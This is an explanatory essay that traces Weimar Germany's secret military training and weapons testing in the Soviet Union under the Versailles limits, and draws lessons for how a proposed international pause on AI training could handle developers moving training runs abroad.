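# Weimar Germany's secret rearmament in the Soviet Union and what it suggests for a pause on AI training

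## Background: the Versailles limits and a pause on AI training

Between 1922 and 1933 the German army ran a secret military programme in the Soviet Union. The Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace between Germany and the Allies of the First World War, barred Germany from having an air force, tanks or poison gas. Allied officers could inspect any place in Germany, but they had no such right in the Soviet Union. So the army sent pilots and tank officers there to train, and German firms sent forbidden prototypes for testing.

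Historians mostly study the episode for its part in the origins of the Second World War, but it also bears on the current debate over pausing AI training. Several AI developers and some legislators want to slow or halt the training of the most advanced models, and a developer under such a halt might move the work to a country that had not joined it. The German army did something very similar in the Soviet Union for about a decade, and the archives have since opened. The historian Ian Johnson used files from both countries for *Sowing the Wind*, published by War on the Rocks, and for later work.

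### What Part V limited

The military, naval and air clauses made up Part V of the treaty, Articles 159 to 213. Tanner (1992), in a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, goes through them in detail. The main limits were these:

- **Army:** at most 100,000 men, officers included, in no more than seven infantry and three cavalry divisions (Article 160). All had to be volunteers (Article 173).
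- **General Staff:** Germany had to dissolve the body of officers that had planned its wars (Article 160).
- **Tanks and poison gas:** Germany could neither make nor import them, and the same went for armoured cars (Article 171).
- **Air force:** none, for the army or the navy (Article 198).
- **Navy:** no submarines, and only a small surface fleet with six battleships at its core (Articles 181 to 197).
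- **Arms trade:** no import or export of war material (Article 170). Even permitted weapons could come only from factories that the Allies had approved (Article 168).

The limit of 100,000 men was a compromise between Britain and France. The Allies first considered 400,000. Britain wanted a volunteer army because it feared that a conscript one would set a precedent for its own forces, and France agreed in exchange for a much smaller total. Marshal Foch, the French commander, also wanted to control German military spending, but the negotiators left that out. Tanner points out that Germany took advantage of this by investing heavily in military research.

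Part V had no end date. Its preamble presented German disarmament as a first step towards arms limits for all nations, but those limits never followed. German governments pressed to revise the clauses for as long as they lasted. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty* (1919), the army broke the rules at home from the outset, hiding weapons and arming an illegal paramilitary force.

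To check compliance, the Allies set up separate commissions for the army, the navy and the air force. The most important one here is the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission (the Control Commission). A French general led it, and its officers came from France, Britain, Italy, Belgium and Japan. The United States sent nobody because the Senate had refused to ratify the treaty. Article 205 let the officers go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they thought desirable. The German authorities had to destroy the surplus weapons themselves under the Commission's supervision. Inspections began in September 1919 and ended early in 1927, with a break of almost two years after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in 1923. Military experts stayed on under the League of Nations until 1930, but they had no right to inspect sites.

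### Why Germany and Soviet Russia turned to each other

The victors invited no Russian delegates to the peace conference. Russia was in a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were fighting all five major powers writing the settlement. Germany had no part in negotiating its terms. Johnson writes in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* that the two states had little in common politically but shared an interest in seeing the new order fail. Before the war, each had also been the other's most important trading partner, with Russia exporting raw materials and Germany exporting manufactured goods.

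Shared hostility to Poland brought the German and Soviet armies together. The new Polish state had taken land from both countries and was an ally of France. In August 1920, with the Red Army close to Warsaw, General Hans von Seeckt wrote to his senior officers that Poland "must and will be wiped off the map". He expected its fall to remove one of the main supports of the Versailles settlement.

Hale (1989), in *German-Soviet Military Relations in the Era of Rapallo*, argues that the Red Army's defeat at Warsaw changed the relationship between Germany and Soviet Russia. Until then, both had hoped to destroy Poland with the forces they already had. Afterwards, both concluded that they would have to rebuild their armies and arms industries first, and their talks turned to factories and weapons.

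Each country could supply what the other needed. Soviet industry was in ruins, and Leon Trotsky, who headed the Red Army, wanted foreign capital and expertise to modernise it. Germany had engineers and arms firms whose work the treaty had outlawed. Seeckt wanted to keep those specialists employed and their designs up to date somewhere Allied inspectors could not visit.

### Seeckt, Sondergruppe R and the Rapallo Treaty

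Seeckt commanded the Reichswehr, the armed forces of the Weimar Republic, from 1920 to 1926. Before that he ran the Truppenamt, or Troop Office, which carried on much of the work of the banned General Staff under another name. His first contacts with Moscow were improvised. In 1919 the Berlin authorities were holding Karl Radek, a senior Bolshevik who had entered the country illegally to help a revolution, and German officers made sure he was comfortable.

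The go-between was Enver Pasha, a former Ottoman war minister in hiding in Germany, whom Seeckt knew from wartime service in Turkey. Enver's first flight east, which carried sensitive German military papers, ended in Lithuania, where the authorities detained him. He reached Moscow in the summer of 1920 and reported that a faction around Trotsky wanted an understanding with Germany. Johnson treats Enver as Seeckt's envoy throughout, while Hale thinks Seeckt was probably behind Enver's early visit to Radek, though nobody has proved it.

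Seeckt then set up Sondergruppe R ("Special Group R", R for Russia), a secret office inside the Truppenamt. Hale, like most historians of the period, dates it to November 1920; Johnson dates it to 1921. The office had to find German arms firms willing to work in Soviet Russia and guide them through the negotiations.

Progress was slow. In the spring of 1921 a mission inspected Soviet arms factories and found them in such disrepair that its army member, Oskar von Niedermayer, advised building new ones. That needed capital, and the firms would not risk theirs unless somebody covered their losses. Seeckt went to the chancellor, Joseph Wirth, who reportedly gave him 75 million marks that autumn. Few others in the government knew. Earlier that year Seeckt, Wirth and the diplomat Ago von Maltzan had met and decided not to inform the president. In March 1922 the aircraft maker Junkers signed its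 first contracts with the Soviet government, and Sondergruppe R put up 40 million marks to cover possible losses. Records of these dealings are patchy because the officers involved regularly destroyed their papers, as one of them later admitted.

Germany and Soviet Russia signed the Treaty of Rapallo on 16 April 1922 in the Italian town of that name, during an economic conference at nearby Genoa. They restored diplomatic relations, dropped their financial claims on each other and agreed to expand trade. Rumours spread that the treaty had a military annex. A Riga newspaper printed a supposed text before the end of the month, and *The Times* of London reprinted it. Historians who went through the German files after 1945 found no such annex.

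The two governments' denials were accurate in a narrow sense. The reference publisher EBSCO describes a separate secret agreement on military cooperation, which the two sides signed in July 1922 under the title of a provisional trade agreement. Hale argues that the army also helped bring about Rapallo itself, since officials who knew of Seeckt's plans took part in the negotiations, but she acknowledges that her evidence is circumstantial. It is much better established that Junkers signed a month before Rapallo, so the treaty gave diplomatic cover and government support to an arrangement that the army had already begun.

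| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 1919 | Germany signs the Treaty of Versailles | Tanner |
| September 1919 | Allied officers begin inspections in Germany | Tanner |
| August 1920 | Enver Pasha opens talks with Trotsky | Johnson |
| November 1920 | Seeckt forms Sondergruppe R | Hale |
| March 1922 | Junkers signs its first contracts with the Soviet government | Hale |
| April 1922 | Germany and Soviet Russia sign the Treaty of Rapallo | Hale |
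| July 1922 | The two sides sign a secret military agreement | EBSCO |
| 1925 | The Reichswehr leases an airfield at Lipetsk | Johnson |
| August 1926 | The two armies agree on joint poison gas research | Johnson |
| December 1926 | The *Manchester Guardian* exposes the cooperation | War on the Rocks |
| Early 1927 | The Control Commission ends its work | Tanner |
| 1933 | The joint bases close | War on the Rocks |
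| 1935 | The German air force re-emerges in the open | War on the Rocks |

### What a training pause would limit

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. In a training run, computers set these weights by feeding the model enormous amounts of data, measuring how far its output is from the target, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this process, often for weeks or months. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a run takes, is the usual measure of its size. One chip would take far too long, so developers use a cluster, a large group of AI chips linked to train one model together.

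A training pause is an agreed or imposed halt to training models above a stated size or capability. It need not stop people from using existing models.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of a treaty to pause AI training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) as a likely cause of human extinction. The draft is unusually concrete, which makes it useful even to readers who don't share that view. It prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. These limits are low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download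 when the draft appeared, took about four times the upper limit to train.

Such proposals focus on chips because they are the part of AI development that outsiders can most easily find and count. Training methods are harder to track because they can be sent by email. Advanced AI chips are expensive and specialised, a small number of companies make them, and training a frontier model takes thousands. Scher and colleagues propose that governments locate existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

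Cluster size matters so much because it determines how long a training run takes. If one H100 performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, which is a generous assumption, 16 of them would need about two years of continuous running to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, while 10,000 would need little more than a day.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in a fixed FLOP ceiling. Training methods and data keep improving, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, and the ceiling would slowly come to permit capabilities it once ruled out. They propose restricting some AI research as well, but research is much harder to check than a building full of chips.

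### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

The idea of a pause has moved quickly from advocacy groups to AI companies. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that a worldwide slowdown at the frontier would "likely be a good thing", but warned that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead. Anthropic wrote of giving the world the option to slow down, which is weaker than The Straits Times' headline, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow the pace. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers backed the call, while policymakers gave it a mixed reception.

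A slowdown is a weaker demand than a pause, but even that may be hard to agree on. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). By early December 2026 no government had put a training pause into force.

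Any pause would have to deal with countries that stay outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Besides the risk that rivals continue their own work, the German case suggests that a developer bound by a pause could direct its own training run on a cluster abroad, much as the Reichswehr directed its own flying school at Lipetsk. The country that allows this is a host state, and the arrangement is foreign hosting. Those who write and check a training pause would have to consider, as the Allies did in the 1920s, what happens to a limit when the limited activity can move to another country.

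## Limits that stop at a border

Any limit on arms or AI training has to specify whom it binds, where it applies, and where inspectors may go. These questions are easy to confuse when the work stays at home, because the same border settles all three. They had different answers for Germany's programme in the Soviet Union. Some of Germany's duties under Part V of the Versailles Treaty still applied to its officers at their flying school in Lipetsk, but the inspectors' right of entry ended at the German border, and the Soviet government was not a party to the treaty.

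### Whom Part V bound, and where

Part V of the Treaty of Versailles bound the German state and placed few duties directly on firms or private citizens. Article 211 gave Germany three months to bring its laws into line with Part V and required it to keep them that way, which left German courts and police to deal with any arms maker who ignored the rules.

No general clause fixed the territory. Each article has its own wording, and the wording varies a good deal, as the full text in HistoryCentral's *Peace Treaty of Versailles* shows:

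| Article | What it limited | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 168 | Making, storing or designing arms outside factories the Allies had approved | No place named |
| 170 | Importing war material, exporting it, or making it for foreign countries | Imports "into Germany"; no place named for manufacture |
| 171 | Making or importing poison gas and tanks | Germany |
| 176 | Military schools, at most one for each arm of the army | "in Germany" |
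| 179 | Military missions abroad, and Germans serving as military instructors abroad | "any foreign country" |
| 191 | Building or acquiring submarines | "in Germany" |
| 198 | Military and naval air forces | No place named |
| 201 | Making or importing aircraft and engines, for six months | "all German territory" |

The restrictions on an air force reached further than those on tanks. Article 198 limited what the German armed forces could include, so it covered a squadron in Russia as much as one in Bavaria. For tanks, Article 171 covered only manufacture and import, not owning one or learning to command one in another country.

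The drafters considered German work abroad at least occasionally. Article 197 barred Germany for three months from building high-power radio stations "in her own territory or that of Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria or Turkey", its allies in the war. They wrote no similar ban on foreign work for aircraft, tanks or gas.

Article 179 is the clause that deals most directly with foreign countries. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919), Germany agreed to send no military, naval or air mission abroad. It also agreed to take "appropriate measures" to stop its nationals from leaving to join or help train foreign forces, or to give military instruction in any foreign country. In the next paragraph, the Allies agreed in turn not to employ Germans as military instructors, though France could go on recruiting for its Foreign Legion.

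That second paragraph matters here because it puts a duty on the host state. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. The opening of the *Treaty of Peace with Germany* lists 27 powers on the Allied side, including Liberia and the Hedjaz, and Russia is not among them.

Germany's later military missions fit the same pattern. In 1939 it had missions in China, Argentina, Colombia and El Salvador, according to a note in the U.S. State Department's *Chapter III.—Recruiting and military training (Art. 173 to 179)*. China had refused to sign the treaty, and the other three are not listed among its parties. But Part V was no longer enforced by 1939, so this is weak evidence about the 1920s.

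### Where the Allies could check

Article 205 gave the Allied commissions access to all of Germany but to no other country. Article 203 may have narrowed their powers further. It put them in charge of clauses that had a deadline, such as the surrender of surplus guns within two months. The bans on an air force and on missions abroad had no deadline, so a German lawyer could argue that they were outside the commissions' authority.

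Article 208, however, required Germany to give the Control Commission whatever information and documents the Commission thought necessary for the "complete execution" of the military clauses. The wording of that requirement did not restrict the documents to events in Germany, so in principle an Allied officer in Berlin could have demanded the payroll of a German unit in Russia. The officer would first have had to learn that the unit existed, and then to trust the papers Germany supplied.

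The air inspectors' commission had also closed early, in March 1922, the same month Junkers signed its first contracts with the Soviet government. A smaller Committee of Guarantee carried on until August 1926, according to the notes to the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*.

Article 213 was meant to last longer. It obliged Germany to "give every facility" for any investigation that the Council of the League of Nations ordered, if necessary by majority vote, and it did not mention territory. The U.S. State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)* describes the scheme the Council drew up in 1924, under which any member government could pass on information and ask for an investigation. Teams of at least three experts from different countries would then carry it out, with wide rights of entry and search.

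The Soviet Union, which stayed outside the League until 1934, could have kept such a team out of Lipetsk by refusing the investigators visas. Germany could at most have been required to open its own hangars. The Council never used its power to investigate Germany, which had itself taken a seat on the Council in 1926.

Its only case concerned Hungary. In January 1928, Austrian customs officers at a border station stopped five railway wagons of machine-gun parts from Italy, which the shipping papers listed as "machine parts". The Council took up the matter but could not establish where the shipment was going.

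### Violation or circumvention?

A government circumvents a limit when it defeats the limit's purpose by means the wording does not cover. If accused, it can admit the facts and point to the text, whereas a government accused of violating the wording has to deny the facts.

German officers learned to fly at a Soviet airfield, which looks like a violation of several articles at once. If the trainees were serving soldiers, the armed forces had a flying branch, which Article 198 prohibited. If the army had discharged them beforehand, Article 175 barred former officers from "any military exercise whether theoretical or practical", wherever it took place. Their instructors were giving air instruction in a foreign country, which Article 179 obliged Germany to prevent. Article 160 restricted the army "exclusively" to keeping order at home and controlling the frontiers, and a flying school on the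 Voronezh river hardly fits either purpose.

One could argue in the school's defence that a few classes of pilots are not an air force, and that a school is not a military mission, which ordinarily goes out to advise another government. Article 179 was evidently written to stop Germans from teaching foreigners, and here Germans were teaching Germans. The point about missions is fairly good. Article 176 even helps the defence, because it limited the number of military schools only "in Germany". But anyone who accepts the whole argument must also accept the unlikely claim that army officers, training on army orders at an airfield leased by the army, had no connection with the armed forces of Germany.

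Junkers is a harder case because it was a private company, and Article 198 limits the armed forces. Article 201 covered only German territory, and as written it lasted six months from 10 January 1920, when the treaty took effect (U.S. State Department, *Status of the Treaties of the Conference*). The Allies later prolonged the ban but did not extend it to other countries. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the American government's arms control agency, accordingly treats forbidden production abroad by private firms as a way round the treaty that could count as legal.

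The wording of two articles raises an objection to that conclusion. Article 170 bans the manufacture of war material for foreign countries without specifying a location, while Article 192, its naval counterpart, bans manufacture "in German territory". A strict reader could infer that Article 170 also covers a German-owned factory in Russia. More likely, the drafters were thinking of a plant in the Ruhr filling foreign orders, and nobody paid attention to the missing words.

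Article 168 is the more serious obstacle, because it ordered the closure of every unapproved establishment that designed arms, as well as those that made them. If engineers designed a bomber in an office in Germany, that office broke the treaty even if the bomber was built entirely near Moscow. A firm that wanted to comply with the wording would have had to move its design work abroad too.

The army's Sondergruppe R had put up money to cover Junkers' possible losses, which made the venture army policy and no longer just business. But no article of Part V stopped Germany from paying for arms production elsewhere, because the negotiators had left out the control over military spending that Foch wanted. Under the treaty's wording, a Junkers factory abroad was mostly a way around the limits, though the work at the design office in Germany probably violated them.

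If a foreign company hired German designers, who emigrated and drew aircraft for it, nobody could name a violation. Article 179 covered Germans who joined foreign forces or instructed them, and the designers did neither. Article 168 closed establishments, but the people who had worked in them could leave. The Allies had promised not to hire Germans as instructors, and that promise did not cover engineers.

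The arrangement is foreign hosting, and therefore a circumvention, if the German army placed the designers with the company, directs their work and receives the drawings. Otherwise, the designers have only changed employers. Part V gave nobody a reason to collect the facts needed to tell which is the case.

### How later treaties dealt with activity abroad

After the Second World War the victors barred Germany's former allies from cooperating with Germany and Japan on armaments, as Tanner notes in a survey of arms limits on defeated states. This closed a gap Versailles had left, but only for potential partners that had also lost the war and had to accept the victors' terms.

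The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, restricts states that could help others arm, and they accepted this duty without first being defeated in a war. In Article I, the states with nuclear weapons promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" any state without them to make or acquire them. A similar rule in the 1920s would have made hosting German rearmament a Soviet breach in its own right, but only if the Soviet Union had been a party. Scher and colleagues, who quote the clause as a precedent for their draft AI treaty, point out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining, and that North Korea did so after joining and leaving.

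Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each party to extend its criminal law to forbidden acts that its nationals commit anywhere in the world, so a chemist cannot escape the ban by taking a job abroad. The clause covers only individuals, so a company's foreign subsidiary falls outside it, although a director who is a national of a party is still covered. It also relies on a home government that is willing to prosecute, and in Weimar Germany the accused would have included the commander of the army.

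The same convention has a rule that would fit a case like Lipetsk. Under its verification annex, a party with a facility in a country outside the convention must take all necessary measures to get inspectors in, and if it fails, it must show that it tried. The host country still has no obligations under the convention, but the party can no longer use the border as an excuse, as Germany could have done under Article 205.

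The Soviet Union and the United States took another approach in SALT II, their 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Article XII committed each side not to circumvent the treaty through any other state or in any other manner. Such a clause makes every circumvention a violation, so it would have covered the Junkers contracts, and also the foreign company with its German designers if the army was behind it.

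The breadth of SALT II's non-circumvention clause also caused a problem. America's NATO allies worried that the Soviet Union would use the clause against American help with their own missiles, and the United States had to assure them that existing cooperation would continue. SALT II never came into force because the United States did not ratify it, so we don't know how the two sides would have settled a dispute over what counted as circumvention.

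START, the 1991 treaty that cut the same class of weapons, had narrower rules. Neither side could base the weapons it limited outside its own territory or transfer them to other countries. The treaty made an exception for existing patterns of cooperation, which protected American missile sales to Britain. A basing rule is much easier to apply because it depends on where a missile is, and nobody has to prove a motive. But the drafters must know in advance which objects to name, and the Versailles drafters would have had to foresee a German flying school abroad.

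### What a draft AI treaty would cover

The draft by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, is the most detailed proposal for a training pause. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence and has much the same structure. The main difference is that the November draft gives control to a council that at first consists only of the United States and China, while the sister version has a council of 15 states.

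Under Article IV of the November draft, which bans large training runs, each government agrees not to conduct such runs itself and not to permit them by "any entity within its jurisdiction". The first commitment, like Article 198 of Versailles, names no place, so a government laboratory that trained on a rented cluster in another country would still break it.

Most frontier developers are companies, however, and how far the limits reach them depends on the meaning of "jurisdiction". The draft defines twenty terms but not this one. Elsewhere it refers to "borders and jurisdictions", so the drafters presumably meant jurisdiction to extend beyond borders. Under international law, a state has full authority on its own territory and may also regulate its citizens and the companies registered there when they act abroad. Its claim over a foreign subsidiary is much weaker, because the subsidiary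 is a separate company under the host country's law, and governments have disputed such claims for decades.

An AI equivalent of Lipetsk would be a developer from a member country training a model above the limit on a cluster in a country that has not joined the treaty. If the developer does so in its own name, its home government has probably broken the treaty by permitting the run. If it uses a subsidiary registered in the host country, the home government can plausibly argue that the run took place outside its jurisdiction, as in the Junkers case. If the host were a member, this question would hardly arise, because the host would be permitting a forbidden run on its own soil.

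The sister version comes closer to an answer in its article on research. Article VIII forbids members to assist banned research, including by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching" and several other means. The list describes fairly well what the German and Soviet armies did for each other. But it applies to research that a new international agency would have classified as banned. A very large training run that uses old, familiar methods is not obviously research, and the article on training has no such list.

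The general promise in Article I not to "engage in or permit" activities that materially advance towards superintelligence may cover a government that secretly pays for a training run abroad. It would be safer to copy the list into the article on training and to add that a government is responsible for any run its companies direct or pay for, regardless of where it happens or what the subsidiary is called.

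The draft goes well beyond Part V in dealing with designers who move abroad. Under Article IX of the If Anyone Builds It version, the agency could monitor the employment and whereabouts of people who had worked on restricted research, so it could notice if a dozen of them joined the same foreign company. The article would not stop them from going. Monitoring people who have done nothing wrong is also an uncomfortable power for any agency to hold, and democratic governments might well refuse to grant it.

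Article I of the November draft would deny non-members the AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Members would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips across a border and wait for approval. In the sister version, sales to non-members carry a "presumption of denial". No treaty can bind a country that has not joined it, so these rules try to keep the equipment away from hosts that refuse to join. Article 170 of the Versailles treaty was a small-scale equivalent. It banned German arms exports, but nobody restricted what the Soviet Union could buy from other countries.

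A non-member can also accept inspection by separate agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest this for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and whose status would complicate its membership. Taiwan is also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan, however, has good reasons to cooperate. A country that made a business of hosting forbidden training would have strong reasons to refuse inspection, as the Soviet Union did in the 1920s.

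The draft treaty gives inspectors no right to enter a non-member country that refuses them. The sister version requires members to admit a challenge inspection, one that targets a suspected site, within 24 hours, but this rule does not bind non-members. Members are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous activity in non-member countries. Even members could escape inspection under the November draft, because its council must approve challenge inspections by consensus. As long as the United States and China are the council's only two members, either could block an inspection of a site belonging to one of its own developers in a third country. The sister version requires only a majority of its 15-member council.

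The sister version provides for force in place of inspection. Article XII lets members take "Protective Actions" against anyone, member or not, if there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. They should begin with sanctions and visa bans, except in emergencies. As a last resort, they may sabotage computers, seize clusters or destroy them by military action. The Allies had no such plan for the Soviet Union.

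The legal basis for such a strike is doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter and extends it to action before any attack. Many international lawyers reject that extension unless an attack is imminent. Members would agree not to treat the strike as aggression, but the host country would not be a party to that agreement and could treat the bombing of a data centre on its soil as an act of war.

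## How the Soviet Union hosted German training and testing

From 1925 the Reichswehr ran a flying school at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. A tank school near Kazan and a poison gas test site on the Volga followed. The Soviets expected much in return.

Speidel (1953), in *Reichswehr und Rote Armee*, describes in detail how the bases worked. Helm Speidel was one of the few officers who knew about the programme between 1927 and 1933. He helped plan it in the ministry's secret air office and also flew in Russia. He wrote from memory because few papers had survived, but the journal's editor checked some details against other evidence and found them accurate.

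### Command and money

The army ran the bases from Berlin. A secret office in the Truppenamt, T3, dealt with the politics and the disguise. Each base also answered to an inspectorate in the Reichswehr ministry, which chose its staff, set its work and supplied its money. Lipetsk answered to the air inspectorate, the gas site to the artillery inspectorate, and the tank school to the motor transport inspectorate.

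Zentrale Moskau, an outpost in Moscow, negotiated with the Soviet authorities and made local purchases for the bases. Junge, in *Lipetsk, the hidden German flying school*, names Hermann von der Lieth-Thomsen as the outpost's head from 1925 to 1928. He had been chief of staff of the German air service during the First World War.

The money came from the German defence budget, which the Reichstag, the parliament, had to approve. According to Speidel, the ministry's planners first gathered the illegal projects into a "blue budget", which only cabinet members and a few trusted members of the budget committee saw. For the full parliament, officials replaced the blue budget with invented items that sounded reasonable. After the Reichstag approved the money, officials took the hidden sums back out.

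The air inspectorate did not officially exist, so it had only a blue budget. It spent about 10 million marks a year: roughly 5 million on flying in Germany, 3 million on developing and testing equipment in both countries, and 2 million on Lipetsk. The foreign base therefore took about a fifth of the money, or somewhat more with its share of the testing, and a search abroad could have found only the smallest part of the programme. Pilots could learn to fly at civilian schools in Germany, and firms could design and build aircraft there. The army needed Russia only for work that it could not pass off as civilian, above all flying and practising combat in armed aircraft.

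Speidel puts the spending on Lipetsk at exactly 2 million marks every year. Such a round, unchanging figure is suspicious, and Junge gives nearly 4 million for 1929. Speidel's figure also leaves out the initial construction and the first aircraft, which the army paid for from other funds.

Zentrale Moskau drew roubles from the Soviet government at an agreed rate of 2.16 marks per rouble. The rate stayed fixed while Soviet prices and wages rose, so the Germans got steadily less for their marks. The loss was serious because the bases employed many hundreds of Russian workers. Zentrale Moskau bargained for concessions such as the Soviet army's reduced rail fares, and when that was not enough, the Germans dropped individual projects.

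### Lipetsk, the flying school

The Soviet air force first offered an airfield at Odessa on the Black Sea, which would also have suited seaplanes. When the German navy dropped out of the plan, the army no longer needed the coast and accepted Lipetsk, a spa town about 400 kilometres south-south-east of Moscow. Building began in 1924, and the two sides signed a secret agreement on 15 April 1925. According to Junge, the agreement let the Germans train, fly freely and test prototypes, and in return the Soviet air force could fly those prototypes and receive the technical knowledge.

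The school was disguised as the "4th Squadron" of a Soviet unit, with a few obsolete Soviet reconnaissance aircraft on the field to support the story. Soviet guards kept outsiders away, but the Germans ran everything inside the fence. The Soviets supplied stone and timber, and the Germans shipped in the rest. By 1928 they had five large hangars, workshops, engine test stands, housing and a modern hospital. Walter Stahr, a retired major who had led a fighter squadron on the Western Front, commanded the school for its first five years.

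About 60 Germans lived there all year. In summer, some 50 trainees and 70 to 100 equipment testers joined them. After 1930, when testing became the main activity, the total rose to about 300. Many more Russians than Germans worked there. Junge counts more than 267 Russians and 35 Germans in the staff section alone.

In 1925 wartime fighter pilots came to refresh their skills, and the permanent staff learned to instruct. Serving officers started fighter training in 1926. From 1928 the fighter courses took only young men just out of school who were about to join the army, because they coped better with the strain and the army could expect more years of flying from them.

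That year the school also began to train observers, who navigated, took photographs and directed artillery from the second seat. They spent six months on theory in Berlin and six months flying at Lipetsk. At the end, the whole course moved to a Soviet training ground near Voronezh, where the observers corrected the aim of Soviet guns by radio.

The school had about 60 aircraft in 1929, most of them Fokker D.XIII fighters from the Netherlands. These had been among the fastest in the world when the army bought them, but it never replaced them. They climbed poorly and the school was short of oxygen equipment, so pilots could not properly practise fighting at high altitude. Partly for this reason, the instructors turned to low-level attacks and fitted the fighters with bombs. Speidel admits that the school's aircraft fell further behind modern types every year.

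The testers tried out equipment in Germany whenever they could do so without arousing suspicion. They could test aerial cameras there because German firms legally sold them to survey companies. Bombs, aircraft guns and bombsights had no civilian use, so the testers took them to Lipetsk. After the 1931 season, the army chose its standard types from the aircraft that had passed: two long-range reconnaissance aircraft, two short-range ones and two fighters. It prepared the drawings and tooling plans but held off ordering the aircraft in quantity, because they would soon have been out of date.

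### How many pilots Lipetsk trained

Some accounts credit Lipetsk with training 1,200 pilots, which is far too many. The school's summer courses had room for about 50 people at a time, including observers. Even if every place had gone to a new pilot for eight summers, the total would have been about 400.

Speidel reports that Lipetsk trained about 120 fighter pilots between 1925 and 1933, and about 100 observers between 1928 and 1930. He was well placed to know, because planners in his office treated the school's output as a fixed quantity when they worked out how many squadrons Germany could form. Junge repeats both figures, but she lists Speidel's article among her sources, so her agreement adds little. She adds that 30 of the 120 pilots had already flown in the First World War and 20 were civilians, which leaves about 70 serving or future officers over the whole period. That fits the school's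 target of ten new fighter pilots a year.

The larger numbers in print mostly count other people:

| Figure | Whom it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 120 | Fighter pilots, 1925 to 1933 | Speidel |
| About 100 | Observers, 1928 to 1930 | Speidel |
| 220 | Ground crew | Junge |
| About 450 | All flying personnel available in 1933, including men who trained in Germany | Speidel |
| Nearly 1,000 | All Germans who lived at Lipetsk at any time | War on the Rocks |

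According to the history magazine site HistoryNet, more than 450 German airmen trained in Russia. This appears to be Speidel's figure of 450 without his qualification that many of them had trained in Germany, using methods worked out at Lipetsk. Johnson's figure in War on the Rocks draws on German and Russian archives. It includes mechanics and engineers, many of whom came for a single season, so it is compatible with 120 fighter pilots. Speidel's count is better founded for trained pilots and observers, and Johnson's for the size of the whole operation. Neither supports the figure of 1,200 pilots.

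### Kama, the tank school

The two armies agreed in December 1926 to set up a tank school, but it did not open until 1929. The school, called Kama, was near Kazan, about 800 kilometres east of Moscow. Its name combined the first letters of Kazan and of Malbrandt, the German officer who had picked the site.

HistoryNet's article gives the most detail on the school, but it calls for some caution because it repeats the discredited story of a secret annex to the Rapallo treaty.

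German firms had been working on tanks since 1925 under the code names "large tractor" and "light tractor". By 1929 they had built six heavy and four light prototypes, which the army shipped to Kazan. Engineers from Krupp and Daimler went too. The Red Army added 30 new tanks, a third of its production that year, whereas at Lipetsk the Germans had to bring their own aircraft. With 40 tanks the school could practise manoeuvres by a whole battalion, which would have been impossible with the ten prototypes alone.

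Thirty German officers completed the course between 1929 and 1933, and another 20 served as instructors. Ludwig von Radelmeier and Josef Harpe were among the commanders. The course was for Germans only, according to HistoryNet, but more than 60 Red Army officers took part in the exercises and war games. Soviet technicians also examined and drove the prototypes. In 1930 and 1931 the Red Army formed new tank units near Kazan to join large manoeuvres with the Germans.

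### Tomka, the gas-testing site

Tomka was an invented cover name for the site. Speidel places it near Saratov on the lower Volga, Junge at Volsk, and War on the Rocks near Samara. Volsk is also on the Volga, upstream of Saratov, so Speidel and Junge probably mean the same site.

The two armies agreed on joint gas research in August 1926. Some of the work took place at Podosinki, near Moscow, which is why Johnson counts four joint bases and Speidel counts three. Tomka opened in about 1928. The artillery inspectorate oversaw the German side and paid for it from its own blue budget.

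Scientists from both countries tested new agents, ways of spreading them and treatments for the wounded. There is much less evidence on staff and equipment than for the other two bases, partly because Speidel was an airman and knew Lipetsk best.

The Soviet Union received a share of the gas test results, and the German army also helped Yakov Fishman, who headed the Soviet chemical weapons programme, hire German scientists and firms that the Versailles ban had put out of business. By 1931, Johnson writes, Germans were managing about half of the Soviet Union's large programme for producing chemical weapons.

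### A trainee's journey

According to Speidel's account, an officer bound for the fighter course in about 1927 first learned to fly at a civilian school in Germany. The school trained sports and airline pilots and quietly took army students as well, but they could not learn to fly fighters there.

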